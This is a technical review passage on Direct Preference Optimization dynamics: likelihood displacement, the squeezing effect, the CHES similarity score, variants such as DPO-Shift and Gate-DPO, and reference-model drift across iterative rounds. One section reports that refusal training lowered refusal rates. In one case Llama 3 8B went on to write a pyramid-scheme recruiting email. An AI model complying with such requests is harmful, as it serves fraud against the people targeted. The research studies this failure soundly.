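Any probability that the chosen and rejected answers together lose goes to other answers. To predict which ones, Razin and colleagues looked at how a language model computes its next-token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding W_z. The dot product W_z · h is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

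If both answers are single tokens, a DPO step moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. The log-probability of any other token z then changes at a rate proportional to

W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected) + a term that is the same for every such token.

The tokens that gain the most probability are therefore those whose unembeddings point along the difference between the two answers, and these tokens may have little to do with the chosen answer.

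A two-dimensional example shows how this can reverse the meaning of an answer. Let the first coordinate represent agreement, with No at (−2, 0), Never at (−3, −1) and Yes at (2, 0). The difference between No and Never is (1, 1). Adding it to h changes the logit of Never by −4, No by −2 and Yes by +2. The loss falls because the logit of No rises relative to that of Never, but the logit of Yes rises relative to both. Never has a lower agreement coordinate than No, so moving h away from Never also moves it towards agreement.

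Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which raises the logit of the chosen token directly. Displacement occurs when the effect through h is stronger than this direct effect. In real models, most of the difference vector is at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding. For No and Never in Gemma 2B, the component along the unembedding of No had length 0.16, and the component at right angles to it had length 3.14.

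Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether a model would make a given statement. They fine-tuned three models for one pass on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with beta at 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose. The table shows the largest fall between any two training steps, but measures gains from the start of training. Each token's gain is averaged over the runs in which it was among the three tokens that rose most.

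| Model | Preference | Largest fall in chosen token | Main gains after 5 steps | Main gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes +0.87 | Yes with a leading space +0.60 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes +0.40 | No and no with a leading space, +0.44 and +0.40 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.88 | Yes +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.82 | No +0.84 |
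| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes +0.53 | yes with a leading space +0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.79 | Sure +0.86 |

The reversal was clearest in OLMo. After five steps of training to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes had risen in all eight remaining runs. By step 25, Yes was no longer among the three tokens that had gained most, and variants of "no" dominated. When the same model was trained with IPO instead of DPO, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.50 after 25 steps, but variants of "no" again dominated by step 100. In Gemma, tokens with the opposite meaning gained noticeable probability in only one or two of the ten runs, and No ended far more probable than it began.

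The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that displacement can reverse a meaning than that it usually does. The early stage may still matter in practice, because most developers train on each pair only once or a few times. The experiment also shows that some of the causes proposed earlier are not necessary for displacement. It occurred even though an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for one prompt and a single pair cannot conflict with others. It also occurred in models that had skipped the supervised fine-tuning.

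### A similarity score for whole answers

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings before each token also matter. Razin and colleagues proved that the rate of change of the chosen answer's log-probability includes a weighted sum of dot products between these embeddings. The weights depend on the model's predictions and are mostly positive in practice. Setting them all to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

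CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − ‖S(chosen)‖²,

where S(answer) is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the answer. In words, the score is the similarity of the chosen answer to the rejected one, minus its similarity to itself. It has the same form as the entanglement condition, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

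To test the prediction, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score and took groups of 512 at five points from the lowest to the highest. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on each group separately. For both models, training on groups with higher scores caused more displacement, while training on those with low scores made the chosen answers more probable. OLMo 1B, trained on pairs from Alpaca Farm, gave similar results. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the answers' final embeddings predicted the outcome.

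The score also depends on the answers' lengths. Suppose both answers have the same average embedding m, but the chosen one has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200. The score is (100 × 200 − 100²) × ‖m‖², or +10,000 × ‖m‖². If the lengths are swapped, it is −20,000 × ‖m‖². High-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback tended to have longer rejected answers, so some of the score's predictive power may come from length. A normalised version uses average embeddings instead of sums and gives zero in both cases.

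### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the falling probabilities to training that pushes down tokens that are already unlikely. Because of the softmax function, a gradient descent step that lowers one token's log-probability raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable token gains most. The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens, with the update applied directly to the logits.

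| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A, the most probable token, gains 0.10, mostly from B and C. B loses almost a third of its probability even though the step targeted D, and B could be the start of a good answer. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration on the most probable token the squeezing effect. Pushing down A instead spreads probability over all the other tokens.

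*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* explains why off-policy pairs can be harmful. When another model wrote the rejected answer, the policy often gives that answer a very low probability from the start. Lowering it further moves probability towards whatever the policy already favours, which may resemble neither answer and can lead to repetitive text. None of the answers tracked during DPO became more probable, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found a similar pattern in Pythia 410M. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the model's own most probable outputs rose by 5.9. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that process images as well as text, and links it to rejected answers that are too easy. The loss on such a pair is already small, but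 the push against the rejected answer remains disproportionately large.

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing is not enough to explain displacement. DPO pushes the chosen answer up while pushing the rejected answer down. If both are single tokens and the hidden embedding is fixed, the two effects cancel exactly on all other logits. Only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change, so the chosen token cannot lose probability. Displacement in the one-token experiments must therefore involve changes in the hidden embeddings.

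The cancellation is exact only when both pushes act on the same next-token prediction. Once two longer answers diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, and squeezing may then occur. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this case. The two explanations are compatible because changes in the embeddings can lower the chosen answer's probability, while squeezing can help determine which outputs become more probable.

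### When refusal training made models less safe

The strongest evidence that displacement can change behaviour comes from a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. They tried to train Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, with about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

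Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a separate reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran one pass of DPO. The loss fell, but so did the refusal rate on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 nats |
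| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 nats |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. In one case, Llama had originally written two short refusals when asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

The preference pairs explain much of the fall in refusals. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. Comparing two refusals gives the model almost no information about whether to refuse, but DPO still widens the margin between them. The two refusals are likely for mostly the same reasons, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the chosen one and of similar refusals. That probability has to go to other responses, and the main alternative to refusing a harmful request is complying with it.

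Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers broke ties at random instead of with the reward model, the results were similar, so unusual scoring by that model was not the cause. They also trained separately on pairs where both answers were refusals and on pairs where neither was. Training on either kind lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset, so the problem seems to be similarity between the paired answers rather than refusals as such.

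The drop might have been smaller at a lower learning rate, since the researchers tried five rates and used the largest that still reduced the training loss. The main point still holds, because the falling loss did not reveal the drop even at that rate.

The result also complicates the advice to use on-policy data. The model being trained generated every answer in these pairs, which should have limited squeezing. In the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-generated pairs produced safer models than pairs with GPT-4o answers. But their method selected the best and worst of several answers, which probably differed more in safety than two random samples would. On-policy answers may help only if they also differ in the quality that training is meant to change.

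### Why displacement is often harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the one-token experiments, a shift from "Yes" to the same word with a leading space was benign, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" was catastrophic.

In the three-way example, training could make the policy either more or less likely to write a good answer. Suppose four-fifths of the other answers are as good as the chosen one, so the policy starts with a 0.70 chance of writing a good answer. If the same share of the other answers is good after training, the chance rises to 0.83, even though the chosen answer's probability has halved. If all the probability that the other answers gain goes to bad ones, the chance falls to 0.55. The loss and the chosen answer's probability are the same in both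 cases.

The researchers suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following. DPO has repeatedly improved models on such tasks even though the probability of chosen answers often falls, and when a question has many good answers, the probability can move to other acceptable ones. They do not claim that catastrophic displacement is widespread. They expect more trouble in mathematics, where few answers are correct and almost any displacement does harm, and they cite earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematical and reasoning tests.

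The source of a chosen answer also affects whether it should become more probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues argue that it should when it comes from a stronger model or an expert, because the goal is then to imitate that answer. When both answers are samples from the model being trained, the chosen one may be only the better of two mediocre attempts, and it is unclear how its probability should change.

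### Changing the data or adding a supervised term

The safety experiment included three attempts to prevent the damage. One kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, and another added a supervised term to the loss. The third replaced the model's own answers with human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench, with one refusal and one non-refusal in every pair. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers, in nats, and the effect on the refusal rate.

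| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on low-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the supervised term |

Among the changes that kept the model's own answers, filtering by CHES improved behaviour most clearly, but much of the displacement remained. The supervised term reversed the displacement but raised refusals less. Judging the two remedies by the probability of chosen answers would therefore have led a developer to pick the less effective one.

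The filter kept only about 18 pairs, so the model also had far less training. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the benefit came from this alone. However, less training alone would not explain why the refusal rate rose above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Razin and colleagues leave open whether the filter also helps with general instruction-following.

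The supervised term adds −λ × log π(chosen) to the loss, where λ sets its strength. For a single pair, this adds λ × ‖g_c‖² to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability changes. The addition is never negative, but it must be large enough to outweigh the entanglement.

DPOP, or DPO-Positive, applies a similar push only when it is needed. As Yuan, Zeng and colleagues describe it, the loss is the same as DPO's while the chosen answer is at least as probable as under the reference model. Below that level, it subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function:

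loss = −log σ(beta × relative margin − λ × max(0, log ref(chosen) − log π(chosen))).

In the three-way example with λ at 1, the loss would be 0.816 if the chosen answer's probability halved, which is higher than before training, and would remain 0.489 if that probability doubled. DPOP therefore gives different losses to two policies that have the same loss under DPO. It still penalises a shift to an equally good rewording, because the penalty depends only on the probability of the exact chosen text.

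### Weakening the push against the rejected answer

Other methods leave the chosen term alone and reduce the influence of the rejected one. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number f, normally a little below 1:

loss = −log σ(beta × log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − f × beta × log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)]).

In the entanglement formulas, lowering f helps the chosen answer but reduces the gain in margin. With squared gradients of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, the first step of ordinary DPO changes the chosen answer's log-probability by −1C and the margin by +3C. With f at 0.75, the changes are +0.25C and +2C. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off in training, where a smaller f raised the probability of chosen answers but reduced reward accuracy. Raising f to 1.05 made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text.

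They tested the effect on behaviour with MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and had GPT-4o score the answers out of ten. Seven of the 16 schedules for f beat DPO with Llama 3 8B, and three beat it with Qwen 2 7B.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
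| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The gains are small, and picking the best of 16 schedules makes them look larger. A large increase in the probability of chosen answers also did not guarantee better scores. With f at 0.95, the model gave tokens in the held-out chosen answers about 4.2 times the probability they had after DPO, on a geometric average, but neither model scored better than DPO on MT-Bench.

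Yang, Jiang and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to compare the two methods' answers, and DPO-Shift consistently won when f was close to 1. But the judge was also given the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each answer was to it. The comparison therefore partly measured resemblance to the chosen answers, which DPO-Shift increases, so it is weaker evidence of general quality.

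A fixed f weakens every rejected answer equally, including those that still need correcting. The method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Gate-DPO, replaces it with a gate that depends on how probable the rejected answer currently is:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.993 and barely changes the update. At 0.05 it is 0.076 and removes most of the push. The gate thus acts mainly on the unlikely answers that cause squeezing. A second version uses the answer's least likely tokens instead of its average, but never cuts the push by more than about 56%. Both versions also slow margin saturation, because a smaller rejected term keeps the gradient weight higher.

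The table shows changes in log-probability, in nats, for Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF. The last column covers answers unrelated to either answer in the pair. Cal-DPO is a DPO variant that ties the implicit reward to a fixed target. Extended fine-tuning, a remedy from Ren and Sutherland, changes the supervised stage before DPO.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
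| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average version | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least-likely version | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO raised the probability of chosen answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. IPO's finite target also limited the fall in probability here, but not in the refusal experiment, where IPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 73 nats for Gemma and 66 for Llama. The models again became less likely to refuse.

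The evidence that gating improves generated answers is much weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 UltraFeedback prompts from Pythia 410M and LLaMA 7B. In each of the 32 comparisons, the gated version won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. With 30 independent prompts, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the lower win rates are compatible with no difference. The comparisons also share prompts and models, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement among 32 separate tests would be. Ordinary DPO had already made LLaMA 7B's chosen answers more probable on this dataset, so the gated version's wins for that model are hard to attribute to correcting displacement.

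Two other proposals target the rejected answer's effect. Bounded DPO (BDPO) limits the rejected answer's influence on the objective, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* explains, but the limit does not depend on the model's current state as a gate does. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the push against rejected answers grows fastest, and argues that an optimiser designed to avoid such regions reduces squeezing.

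## Drift from the reference model and changes of the reference

In preference optimisation, "drift" has two meanings. Policy drift is the distance between the policy and a given reference model, which researchers often measure by KL divergence. Reference drift happens when developers replace the reference model between rounds of training or update it during a run. The loss reflects only part of the policy's drift, and changing the reference changes what every loss value means.

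### Policy drift outside the training pairs

The KL penalty in RLHF averages over answers sampled from the policy, so it applies wherever the policy puts probability. The DPO loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. Suppose the policy and reference model both give the chosen answer a probability of 0.30, the rejected answer 0.20, a polite alternative 0.49 and an abusive one 0.01. If training on other pairs swaps the policy's probabilities for the polite and abusive answers, the loss on this pair stays at 0.693, but the KL divergence rises from zero to 1.87 nats and the policy produces the abusive answer almost half the time.

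Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, recount an argument that links policy drift to likelihood displacement. It starts from an identity:

average of log [π(y)/ref(y)] over answers sampled from the reference model = −KL(reference ‖ policy).

The right-hand side is never positive, so any drift lowers the average log-probability of the answers that the reference model would write. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, so those answers are likely to lose probability. The identity does not show which answers gain it. In a toy decision problem, DPO moved some of the probability to sequences absent from the training data.

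### Replacing the reference between rounds

Iterative DPO deliberately moves the reference model. A typical version repeats four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy as the reference model.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the policy, and have a person or another model label the better and worse ones.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Return to the first step with the trained policy.

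Some versions reuse existing pairs. *sDPO* (2024) divides a dataset into parts, trains on one part at a time, and uses the model from each step as the reference for the next.

Each new reference resets the loss. The table follows a pair with beta at 0.1 through two rounds.

| Point in training | Policy margin | Reference margin | Logged loss | Gradient weight | Loss against original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
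| Start of round one | −20 | −20 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| End of round one | −12 | −20 | 0.371 | 0.310 | 0.371 |
| Start of round two | −12 | −12 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.371 |
| End of round two | −8 | −12 | 0.513 | 0.401 | 0.263 |

The second round ends with a higher loss than the first, although the ranking is closer to correct. The rejected answer is about 163,000 times as probable as the chosen one after round one and about 3,000 times after round two. The loss falls throughout when computed against the original reference. *sDPO* reports that replacing the fine-tuned starting model with the model from the first step raised the average reference margin from −38.6 to −25.1 nats.

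The reset also restores the gradient on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses it for this purpose, moving from easy to difficult pairs and updating the reference after each stage. But the reset strengthens the gradient on well-separated pairs too. It raises the gradient weight of a pair that has gained 40 nats from 0.018 to 0.5, so training again pushes that pair as strongly as a misranked one.

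Repeated resets change the optimum as well as the speed of training. With three-quarters of raters preferring the chosen answer and beta at 0.1, perfect training takes a pair from −20 only to −9. A second round from the new reference takes it to +2. If the reward stays the same, T perfect rounds give

π_T(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(T × r(y)/beta),

where ref is the original reference model. This is also the optimum of a single round at beta/T, so each reset weakens the original constraint.

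*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) likewise describes updating the reference as optimising the reward without regularisation. With a Gemma 7B model and a KL coefficient of 0.1, updating the reference gave scores of 83.9 and 51.2 on two mathematics tests, compared with 79.9 and 48.0 for a fixed reference. The diversity of the generated solutions fell quickly. The ablation tests the fixed reference with only one coefficient, so a smaller one might have closed part of the gap.

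In practice, several rounds can differ from one round with a smaller beta, because training may never reach the optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, on a constructed problem. The starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal answer. Training then makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to approach the maximum reward. Regularly resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each step small without holding the final policy close to the starting model. These results support resets in reinforcement learning and in some related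 methods that sample from the current policy, but they do not cover DPO on a fixed dataset.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tests a DPO-based version of Direct Nash Optimization that uses the policy from the start of each round as its reference. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and then 45.3%. The paper does not include the same procedure with a fixed reference, so the gains may come from the new answers in each round rather than from the changing reference. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o also served as judge and annotator and wrote some of the training answers.

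### How the reference's sharpness changes the target

A new reference can also be more or less confident than the old one. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, considers raising every answer's probability under the reference model to a power α and rescaling. The order of the answers stays the same, but every reference margin is multiplied by α. With beta at 0.1 and three-quarters of raters preferring the chosen answer, the effect on a misranked pair is large:

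| α | Reference margin | Policy margin after perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | +1 |
| 1 | −20 | −9 |
| 2 | −40 | −29 |

All three reference models rank the two answers the same way, but only the flattest leads to a correct ranking. When the reference already ranks a pair correctly, sharpening it raises the target instead. With a reference margin of +20, perfect training ends at a policy margin of +31, or +51 if α is 2. Cho therefore gives the reference term its own coefficient, separate from beta.

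Cho also argues that a policy that starts as a copy of its reference has almost nothing to learn, because its loss is already close to zero. This is true for the hinge loss Cho uses but not for the standard DPO loss, which starts at 0.693.

A reference model that has already been trained on the same pairs can set an extreme target. *sDPO* measured such a model's average reference margin and called it "absurdly high". Developers who use an open model as a reference may face this problem because they often do not know which preference data it was trained on.

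### Moving the reference during training

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), the method that Gorbatovski and colleagues propose, updates the reference within a single run on a fixed dataset. The soft version mixes the two models' parameters after every training step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

Here α is a mixing weight, not Cho's exponent. With α at 0.6, the original reference's share falls to 40% after one step and about 1% after five. The hard version replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy every τ steps and leaves the reference unchanged in between.

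The soft update can make the logged loss almost useless as a measure of progress. If a pair's policy margin rises by the same amount at every step and the margins respond linearly to the parameters, then with α at 0.6 the reference soon trails the policy by only two-thirds of one step's movement. The relative margin then stays close to zero and the loss close to 0.693, even if the policy has moved far from its starting point. Under the hard update, the loss can fall for τ steps and then jump back.

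Gorbatovski and colleagues motivate TR-DPO by noting that the curvature of the DPO loss approaches zero as relative margins grow. They suggest that once training starts to lower the probability of the dataset's answers, the flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference model restores the curvature. In their toy problem, TR-DPO made the chosen sequences more probable and sequences absent from the data less probable. This result is consistent with their explanation but does not isolate curvature as the cause.

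Tests on Llama 3 8B used an α of 0.8 for the soft update and a τ of 32 for the hard one.

| Starting model and measure | DPO | Soft TR-DPO | Hard TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

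The large gain for the base model may partly reflect a weak baseline. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues instead of running DPO themselves. In the HyPO experiments, Yuan and colleagues obtained 24.3% with DPO from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same dataset. IPO gained even more from a moving reference, rising from 14.4% to 29.5% with soft updates, while KTO rose only from 14.2% to 14.7%.

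Direct comparisons with DPO on Pythia models were more mixed. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the 12 comparisons, which covered three model sizes, two datasets and both kinds of update. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it lost on both datasets with soft updates and won on both with hard updates.

The clearest evidence that drift is not harmful in itself comes from experiments on Pythia 2.8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the model with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of beta. They measured every policy's KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model, so all runs had the same baseline, and GPT-4 rated the answers for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. Close to the original model, the two methods scored about the same. Further away, DPO's ratings fell, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak and kept more of its quality. Lowering beta in ordinary DPO did not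 produce the same result.

### How errors carry over

If the policy learns something wrong in one round and then becomes the new reference, the mistake is part of the next baseline. The implicit KL constraint then keeps the policy near this flawed reference instead of the original model.

Fu and Xue (2026) tested this by reversing some of the labels. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, using helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF and a reward model to label new answers. Their own method, TPMM-DPO, builds each new reference model by averaging the parameters of the current and earlier policies with learned weights. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model. The first round is the same for both methods.

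| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

Iterative DPO improved in every round with clean labels, but peaked in the second round with 10% or 30% of labels reversed. The 1.8-point drop that followed at 10% is close to the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts. However, the win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%, as did the average score from the reward model that had labelled the pairs.

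Fu and Xue present the decline at 70% label noise as accumulated noise, but at that level most labels favour the worse answer, so a policy that learned from them correctly would also get worse each round. Merging also helped with clean labels, where TPMM-DPO led by 6.9 points in the third round. Learned weights outperformed a simple average of the models, reaching 68.4% compared with 63.7% at 10% noise.

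A trait can also build up when the labels consistently reward it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) first trained models to show traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. In each later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each cycle started from the latest model and used it as the reference, these two traits grew stronger over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. Some answers in the mystical style became short and repetitive.

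When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting changes both the policy's starting point and its reference, so the experiment does not show which matters more. It does show that repeated preference training can change what a model writes, since the scores came from generated answers.

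One safeguard is to test a new reference before accepting it. Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) do this in *ATLAS* with EvoDPO, which replaces the reference with a candidate only if the candidate's task score improves by a set amount and its estimated KL divergence from the current reference stays within a limit. They used EvoDPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs, with preferences based on how well the programs ran. The table gives ten-seed averages for EvoDPO and EvoTune, a baseline with a fixed reference.

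| Task | Better score | Fixed reference | EvoDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions as rewards change | Higher | −0.5023 | −0.5023 |
| Solving a fluid equation, error | Lower | 0.001829 | 0.000353 |
| Planning a shortest route | Higher | −262.8 | −261.8 |
| Packing items into bins | Higher | −2,023.7 | −2,004.7 |

The error on the fluid equation fell by four-fifths, but the route and packing scores improved by less than 1%. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the test from the effect of updating the reference at all. The KL limit applies to each update, not to the total distance from the original model. For small steps in the same direction, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so after ten accepted updates the policy's KL divergence from the original model could be about 100 times the limit for a single update.

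### Forgetting earlier preferences

Developers may also train on different objectives one after another, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness. The loss in the second stage covers only the new pairs, so it cannot show whether the policy has kept the earlier preference. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four datasets. They used the first-stage model as the training reference for each second stage, but evaluated every model against the original model.

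The table shows what happened to the first objective. Margins are average relative margins multiplied by beta (0.3), and accuracy is reward accuracy on held-out pairs. Both are measured against the original model.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin after each stage | Accuracy after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73, 0.23 | 66.1%, 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93, 0.71 | 67.0%, 61.4% |
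| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 4.05, 3.78 | 86.1%, 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 0.93, 0.72 | 66.0%, 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07, 16.93 | 95.6%, 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62, 1.23 | 67.3%, 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions, then honest | 8.20, 15.11 | 85.1%, 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, then following instructions | 5.33, 13.11 | 82.4%, 84.1% |

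The preference trained first weakened on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 but grew stronger on UltraFeedback, where the two objectives reward similar answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness persisted after later helpfulness training. When helpfulness was trained first, its average margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost ten points, so the average margin alone would not have revealed the decline.

The final helpfulness margin in the first row depends on the fixed baseline. It is +0.23 against the original model, a small remaining gain, and −0.50 against the first-stage model, a large loss. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with the original model can show whether the two stages together left the preference stronger than before training.

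Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs by their per-token policy margin after the first stage to find which ones changed. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the largest margins lost 0.093 nats per token on average, while the quarter with the smallest margins barely changed. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the largest margins gained the most, so a large margin alone does not make a preference fragile.

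The gradients of the old and new objectives were almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that direct conflict between the objectives is not the main cause. This evidence is weak because a slight opposition can add up over hundreds of steps. The measurements also cover only the small added matrices that LoRA trains.

Mixing earlier pairs into later rounds may reduce forgetting. In the Direct Nash Optimization study, each round reused up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that. The final length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9% with these older pairs and 35.0% in a matched run without them. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* suggests that the model trained without older pairs had returned to behaviour that earlier rounds penalised, but it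 reports only overall scores, so this explanation is untested.

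## Whether generated answers improve as the loss falls

The DPO loss depends on answers that existed before training, while users read new answers from the trained model. Many models write better answers after preference training, sometimes much better. But within a single run, the answers can stop improving or get worse while the loss is still falling.

### How stored pairs influence new answers

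A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the probabilities of all later ones. Suppose training on other pairs lowers the probability of a chosen answer's first word from 0.90 to 0.50. The policy now opens 50% of its answers with a different word, up from 10%, and the rest of each answer may change too. The chosen answer's log-probability falls by only 0.59 nats. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, the loss on the pair rises from 0.693 to 0.723 at beta 0.1. If both stored answers begin with that word, the change cancels out and the loss stays the same.

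A large change in the loss can also have little visible effect. If every token of a 300-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as probable and its log-probability rises by 3 nats. If the policy's chance of generating the answer was originally 1 in 10^130, it is still negligible after this increase.

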